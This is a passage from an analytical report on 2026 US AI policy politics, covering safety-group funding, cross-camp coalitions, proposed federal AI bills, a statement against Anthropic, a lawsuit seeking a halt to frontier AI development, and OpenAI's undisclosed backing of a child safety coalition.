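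*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, listed Public Citizen among the declaration's supporters, along with Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and leads the Signal Foundation, and Mike Kubzansky, who heads the Omidyar Network. Three years earlier, the institute had annoyed AI ethics researchers by citing their work in its letter calling for a pause. Now its supporters included people who had spent years working on surveillance and corporate power. They knew who had organised the declaration, and the institute had openly launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million on the same theme.

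Whittaker's and Public Citizen's signatures are good evidence that some on the ethics side will endorse a safety group's project. They are weaker evidence of how that side views Open Philanthropy in particular, because the institute has had other large donors, including Musk's foundation. The text also has 33 principles, enough for almost everyone to find something they like, so someone who cares about monopolies can sign it without being very worried about superintelligence. That was much harder with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023.

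The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest US union federation, said in a separate statement that it supported "the spirit" of the principles, and added eight demands of its own, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. It warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable and wanted workers to help decide when and how employers use the technology. Its reservations were about labour, and it did not object to the institute or its donors.

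Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, gave different reasons for backing the declaration. He thought AI should serve families and American workers, and he accused Silicon Valley of trying to supplant people and families. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has since brought together more than 50 organisations. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, and Frank McCourt, whose Project Liberty also supported the declaration.

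### Representative Trahan's bill

In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put forward a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the strongest state laws on advanced AI into federal law, let state attorneys general enforce them and strengthened the federal government's AI testing centre. In return, it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI for three years, though they could still regulate its use.

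The fifth Demand Progress letter acknowledged that parts of the draft were worthwhile and called for Congress to pass them separately. Its main argument was that nobody can cleanly separate development from use. If a state forbade AI systems to help anyone build a biological weapon, a company would comply mainly by training its model to refuse, and its lawyers could then argue that the state was regulating development. The same argument would apply to a law against discriminatory loan decisions. Even if the company might lose, an attorney general with a small budget would hesitate to fight it in court.

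That argument united the camps, since it applied equally to weapons and discrimination. But accepting the draft might have been a reasonable bargain for a group concerned only with catastrophic risk. Leicht argued in *The Flood* that the safety gains were real and that prominent safety groups had rejected them too quickly. ARI even ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, these ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

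According to Leicht, safety groups had two reasons for the campaign. They expected a better deal later, as more states passed laws and voters paid more attention to AI. They also depended on the alliance that had defeated the 2025 ban. Most of its members, such as unions and child safety groups, would never trade state laws on their own issues for federal rules on advanced models, so a safety group that took the deal would have lost them as allies.

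In 2023 Deborah Raji feared that Open Philanthropy's network would draw attention away from present harms. In the Trahan campaign, however, ARI, which reportedly depended on the same funder, focused on present harms and left out the provisions on advanced AI. The alliance seems to have changed ARI's message more than ARI changed the alliance's. Leicht admits to liking the draft, and ARI may have chosen those themes because they worked well in advertisements. Still, the campaign was a poor fit if Coefficient Giving wanted its grantees to put catastrophic risk first.

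Leicht also worried about funding, mainly because so few organisations received it. Supporters of AI safety had spent $19 million backing Alex Bores in a New York congressional primary, while Leading the Future spent heavily against him, and he lost. When Anthropic wanted to spend on politics, it had only a few established groups to choose from. Leicht argued that if "a tightly-knit cluster" of similar donors funds every safety group, opponents can attack them all at once. He wanted more organisations with different politics, even if they sometimes fought each other.

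### One funder behind the AI Kill Switch Act?

Critics made that attack on the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security suspend or shut down AI products. Lieu had been more doubtful about the danger from AI in 2023. ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the AI Policy Network endorsed the bill.

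The article summarised by thenote.app calls this a "fake movement" because Coefficient Giving is a primary funder of the first three. On that account, the list exaggerates the bill's support. A lawmaker would learn more from five endorsements by groups with separate donors and members than from five by groups that rely on the same grantmaker, because one donor funding a field can produce several organisations with similar views.

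But the charge applies to only three of the five groups, and it is doubtful for the Future of Life Institute. A common funder also does not make the endorsements insincere. These groups exist to campaign about dangerous AI, so it is unsurprising that they supported an emergency power to shut it down. The summary contains no evidence that the groups concealed their donors from Lieu or Moran.

The summary's objections to the bill itself are more useful because they don't depend on who funded the endorsers. They are that the bill doesn't define the secretary's power clearly, gives companies no prompt way to challenge an order in court and changes their duties every year. Start-ups would find those duties harder to afford than large companies would.

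No AI ethics or civil rights group was among the five. A power to shut down dangerous systems in an emergency has little to do with biased hiring software or surveillance, and AI ethics groups may not have particularly wanted to give it to the Department of Homeland Security. The absence of these groups is weak evidence that they were avoiding Coefficient Giving's grantees, because ARI had run a petition with Public Citizen only a year or so earlier.

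### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such systems could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported the center's more specific charges that Anthropic had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

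The signatories were an even more unusual mix than those in New Orleans. They included Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who both warn of extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Those from the ethics side included Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that tests AI for bias and other harms, and Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project had signed the first four Demand Progress letters.

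Émile Torres also signed, under the title "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". TESCREAL is an acronym that Torres and Gebru use for a group of ideologies they oppose, including effective altruism and longtermism. The Center for AI Safety had received money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. If distrust of that money were enough to stop people from signing, Torres would likely have been among the first to refuse.

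It isn't certain how many signatories knew whose project the statement was, though Torres and Chowdhury are experienced enough that they probably did. The statement's web page presents it as the work of "a broad coalition" and lists Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, last among the signatories, but the contact addresses belong to the center. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) said it had "joined" the coalition. Six days later, when the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that the center had led it. People can object to a funder only if they know who is behind a project, a problem that also arose with a child safety coalition funded by OpenAI.

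Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors. In the online discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, one of the three, apparently Tallinn, accepted that pointing to "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. In its statement, the center was therefore attacking a reputation that its own donor may have helped to build. The statement came just before the share sale, when the shares Moskovitz had given to a nonprofit were about to get a market price.

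This statement would probably not exist if Open Philanthropy's grants had bought protection for Anthropic. The center also risked losing future donations, since Stan had reported in September that the next wave of safety funding depended on the AI companies' share sales. The statement is therefore stronger evidence of the center's independence than its support in 2024 for SB 1047, a bill that Anthropic had only wanted to amend.

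The statement isn't conclusive evidence. Moskovitz had given up his personal stake the year before, and Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant was four years old. A charity that no longer needs a donor can attack the donor's investments with little risk. The statement also doesn't show how fellows in congressional offices behave, or whether a grantee would criticise Coefficient Giving itself. Some signatories also had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company.

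The signatories also didn't agree on what to do about AI. Hendrycks said they "disagree on almost everything", and the statement proposes no law. It's much easier to agree that a company is hypocritical than to agree on a bill. Torres, for example, could endorse the statement's criticism of Anthropic without accepting the center's views on extinction, and Verdon could endorse it while opposing most regulation.

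### Public Citizen's lawsuit

Six days before the statement, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

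Although Public Citizen had helped to organise the 2023 briefing on AI and civil rights, it was now using these warnings in court to ask for something close to the pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested that year. At the time, many AI ethics researchers had dismissed them as speculation, or as a way for executives to make their products sound powerful.

Lawyers often use a defendant's own words, so quoting a company's warning that its product endangers humanity doesn't prove that the plaintiff believes it. But Public Citizen had been moving toward concern about extinction for some time. Early in 2026, its report *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) quoted the extinction statement and Geoffrey Hinton beside evidence about suicide, bias and job losses, and called AI "a potentially extinction-inducing technology" that was already causing real harm. In September an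 Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". J.B. Branch, Public Citizen's director of federal AI policy, responded in a statement that Coxon was not the first to leave the industry over safety.

Public Citizen's new position therefore looks sincere, and it brings the group much closer to the AI safety camp on the danger of advanced AI. It is unclear whether funding influenced the change, but the public record of the dispute shows no Open Philanthropy grant to Public Citizen, and the group had plenty of other reasons to reconsider after three years in which AI became far more capable. Its own work on money in politics was about different donors. Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025, and that companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the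 lobbyists hired for that work.

Before it went to court, Public Citizen had also worked with safety groups on the 2025 petition and the 2026 declaration. Perhaps cooperating against preemption made the safety camp's arguments more familiar, or perhaps Public Citizen was willing to cooperate because it already found those arguments more convincing. The dates fit either explanation. Either way, a group from the ethics side could work with ARI and the Future of Life Institute while the argument over who funded them continued.

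## Groups that refused a hidden funder, and proposals for disclosure

In 2026, organisations left or refused to join a child safety campaign in California once they learned that OpenAI was funding it. Although the funder was not Open Philanthropy, this is much clearer evidence that a funder's identity can decide an endorsement than any of the joint letters.

### OpenAI's child safety coalition

In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on children and AI that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that October. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a merged measure, which would have made companies identify young users and shield them from emotional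 manipulation and targeted advertising. Common Sense Media (2026) named itself as the measure's author in its announcement.

OpenAI's support for the ballot measure was therefore public, but its role in the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, the political committee behind the campaign, was much harder to see until the San Francisco Standard reported on it on 1 April. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, summarised the Standard's findings. Three OpenAI lawyers formed the committee on 8 January. OpenAI provided all of the committee's funding and pledged $10 million, a figure that IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* credited to The Wall Street Journal.

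In February the campaign emailed child safety groups about the ballot measure, describing it as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the fine print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. In March the committee's public relations firms instead asked groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety". OpenAI's name did not appear in these emails, or on the coalition's homepage or membership page when the coalition launched on 17 March with 14 member organisations. The emails named several state Assembly members' offices as collaborators, but the offices told the Standard they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

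Someone who searched California's campaign records could have found the committee's connection to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026) gives the committee's registered name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The filing also lists Ann O'Leary for the company. She is the lawyer who said OpenAI's subpoenas were meant to expose conflicts of interest.

Two of the 14 members resigned after learning of OpenAI's role, and a third first heard of it when the Standard called. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* quotes an anonymous organiser describing "a very grimy feeling" and calling the emails "pretty misleading". Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join after discovering OpenAI's involvement. He wanted parents, advocates and public health professionals to decide how to regulate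 AI, and did not want OpenAI to "write their own rules for how they interact with children".

OpenAI had not responded by the time Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* appeared. Wilkins and Zukas quote no explanation from the company for leaving its name out of the emails. In January, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that the partnership appealed greatly to the company, but he was talking about the ballot measure.

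### Why the groups left

The two resignations are the best evidence in the dispute that funding can determine who signs. Both organisations had already accepted the principles, which the Standard considered vague but fairly uncontroversial. The principles had not changed, but both organisations left because of what they learned about the funder. They also learned at the same time that the emails had misled them, so it is hard to say whether they would have stayed if OpenAI had disclosed its role from the start.

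Golin probably wouldn't have joined even if the email had been honest, because he objected to an AI company writing the rules for AI companies. He also disagreed with OpenAI about policy. A week after the Standard's report, he accused Sam Altman in Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) of offering "only half-measures".

Other groups had good reasons to oppose the ballot measure regardless of who was paying for it. In March, EPIC (2026) joined other groups in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure because its protections were too narrow and it would limit families' ability to sue. They also objected to letting companies write the rules for harms they cause. They evidently knew that OpenAI was behind the measure, so their refusal combines objections to the text with distrust of the funder. The resignations are better evidence of how groups reacted to the funder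 itself, because the principles were so bland that they were unlikely to be the reason anyone left.

OpenAI's involvement put off only some child safety groups. Common Sense Media worked openly with the company, and most of the coalition's members had not resigned when the Standard published its report. Some of those members may have known about its involvement all along.

### Comparison with Horizon

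The coalition and the Horizon fellowships differed in several ways that could explain why the first lost supporters so quickly.

| Question | Child safety coalition, 2026 | Horizon fellowships, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the funder named? | Only in a flyer's fine print and a state filing | Yes, on Open Philanthropy's website; it is unclear what Horizon told host offices |
| Did the funder sell the product to be regulated? | Yes | No, but its main donor owned part of Anthropic |
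| Did the funder draft the text? | OpenAI wrote one of the two merged ballot measures; its committee circulated the principles | There is no evidence that it drafted any bill |
| Did anyone ask for a signature? | Yes | No, Horizon offered a fellow |

The request for a signature probably mattered a great deal. A Senate office that takes a Horizon fellow gets a year of free skilled work and makes no public statement about Open Philanthropy, while a nonprofit that endorses a set of principles gets very little and lends its reputation to the organiser. The nonprofit then has to explain itself to its supporters if the organiser turns out to be a company it distrusts. No office seems to have sent its fellow away after Brendan Bordelon's 2023 article, and most of the complaints came from outside researchers and ethics experts.

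A child safety group would be more upset to find itself campaigning for OpenAI than a senator would be to employ someone paid by a foundation, because of the harms attributed to ChatGPT. According to EPIC, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to the product. Zukas adds that Altman also chairs World, which sells a way to verify people's ages, and that age checks for AI would create demand for its product. That is a conflict of interest, though Zukas has no evidence that it was the motive.

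Many nonprofits were already wary of OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* described unease about the subpoenas and about a charitable arm that shares all but one of its board members with the company. Open Philanthropy had critics in 2023 but had not taken legal action against them.

The concealment probably explains the anger better than the refusals. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate influence on politics, said the coalition's website met the "classic definition of astroturfing". That term doesn't fairly describe the first Horizon fellowships, which carried Open Philanthropy's own name, though it is closer to how Horizon's critics imagined them.

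OpenAI has since funded child safety work more openly. In *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* (November 2026), it pledged $2 million to an international research network. If groups that shunned the coalition are willing to accept this money, that would suggest they objected mainly to the secrecy. The evidence would be imperfect, since accepting a research grant is different from endorsing a company's policy.

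### Rules for fellows and borrowed staff

Critics have proposed several remedies since 2023. None that need a new law or ethics rule appear to have been adopted by early December 2026.

Tim Stretton's rule would keep fellows off any issue in which their funder has a policy interest, which would deprive offices of much of their fellows' expertise. Congress could preserve more of that expertise by barring fellows only when their funder, or its main donor, has a financial stake in the companies affected. In 2023 this narrower rule would have kept Horizon's fellows off AI bills because Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic. It would also have applied to the AAAS fellows funded with money from Microsoft and Google, but not to a chemist paid by a scientific society with no such investments. But ethics officials would have to find out what private donors own, and keep checking.

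David Skaggs's remedy, full disclosure of where fellows come from, would let the fellows keep working. It would require some paperwork and might embarrass them. The Senate already requires a report on the source of outside pay, so the main changes would be to extend this requirement to the House and to require disclosure of the original donor as well as the intermediary.

Identifying the funder is harder when an organisation pools money from several donors than when one donor supplies nearly all of it. Suppose Congress required a fellowship programme to name every donor that gave at least 10 percent of its income in the previous year. A form based on Horizon's 2022 income would have named Good Ventures. One based on its 2024 income would probably have named the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which host donor-advised funds, without showing who gave the money.

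The child safety coalition also shows that disclosure needs to appear where members will see it. The coalition's registered name included OpenAI's, but members still didn't know about the company's involvement. A sentence in the email asking for their endorsement would have been more useful than the state filing, though some might then have declined to endorse.

For federal agencies, the obvious remedy is a public register of assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. It could list each person's home organisation, duties and dates, and how much of their salary the agency reimburses, which would show where a donor might be making up the difference. Naming individuals would make it easier to attack them personally, so it might be better to publish only job titles. The Office of Personnel Management rejected even a simple count of assignments as too much work for agencies, and it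 does not appear to have changed its position.

### Unnamed donors to safety groups

Some groups that want AI companies to be more open are secretive about their own money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* examined Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and passes money to three super PACs, one nonpartisan, one Democratic and one Republican. Super PACs must name their donors, but when a nonprofit of this type gives to one, the public sees only the nonprofit's name, not its donors' names.

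Public First Action's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which gave it $20 million on condition that it not use the money to influence federal elections. The nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to the super PACs, so that money must have come from other donors. Anthropic's condition may achieve less than it seems to, because if its gift covers polling and events, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

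Six people gave to the super PACs directly, so their names are public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that using a nonprofit to keep donors anonymous "seems pretty standard", and that he gave because he was worried about the AI industry's political spending. Public First Action would not discuss its donors.

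Its main opponent, the industry super PAC Leading the Future, disclosed more about who pays for its election advertising. It named all its donors, who included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. But it also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not have to name its other supporters. Transformer deserves some credit for reporting that the safety group was less transparent about its election advertising than the industry's group, since Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

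Cohen is right that the practice is common and legal, but that is a weak defence for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Public First Action could publish its donors' names without waiting for a new law, if the donors agreed, though some would probably stop giving. OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics also give donors a decent reason to prefer anonymity, because a named donor could receive one next. The same arguments apply to Horizon, which could ask the people behind its largest gifts for permission to name them.

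### More donors

A wider mix of donors would ease Leicht's worry that safety groups all depend on similar funders. Unlike the other remedies, this one may happen without anyone adopting it. In September 2026, Stan estimated the next wave of giving at $40 billion a year.

But the new donors would mostly be people who got rich from AI companies. Critics could no longer complain that a single billionaire pays for everything, but they would have a stronger complaint about conflicts of interest. Donors with no stake in AI would be better in this respect. Horizon has a few, such as the Packard Foundation, but they have given little.

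### Experts on the public payroll

Congress could avoid most of these problems by paying for its own specialists. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute asked Transformer why Congress is "leaning on the tech private sector to supply brain power" when it can hire that expertise directly. He still thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, particularly when fellows stay in government. In his view, few politicians will argue for more congressional staff because voters assume there are already too many.

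In late October 2026 Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. His co-sponsors include the Republican Jay Obernolte. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will 2026) reports that the office would have to answer lawmakers' questions within two weeks. The bill provides no money. Supporters most recently asked for $6 million, but Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a real equivalent of the old office would cost closer to $100 million a year.

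The bill might also recreate the problem it is meant to solve. The office's staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year. Unless the office paid their full salaries, people would soon ask who else was funding them. Similar bills have failed in earlier Congresses, and this one had only about two months to pass when Takano introduced it.

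The POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps Congress use technology, has a cheaper proposal. Its *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Wilson) asks for $1 million to set up a six-person Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH, which would mainly teach House members and their aides to use AI tools. Microsoft currently delivers the House's own training, so a public office would at least reduce the House's dependence on a company that sells such tools. But learning to use a chatbot doesn't teach an aide to judge whether a licensing threshold is too high, so C-TECH would not replace a Horizon fellow who advises on AI bills.

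The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill for Congress in May 2026. The committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Legislative Branch Appropriations Act* (2026) does not mention C-TECH among the bill's main provisions. According to its *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee also proposed cutting GAO's budget by $200 million, or 200 times the cost of C-TECH, to $611.9 million. GAO's science team does some of the work of the old technology office.

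The quarrel over GAO is mostly about its findings that the Trump administration broke budget laws, and has little to do with technology. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reported that Senate Republicans released a draft in November that would instead raise GAO's funding by nearly 6 percent, to $860 million. Congress has until 11 December to agree on a figure or pass another temporary funding bill.
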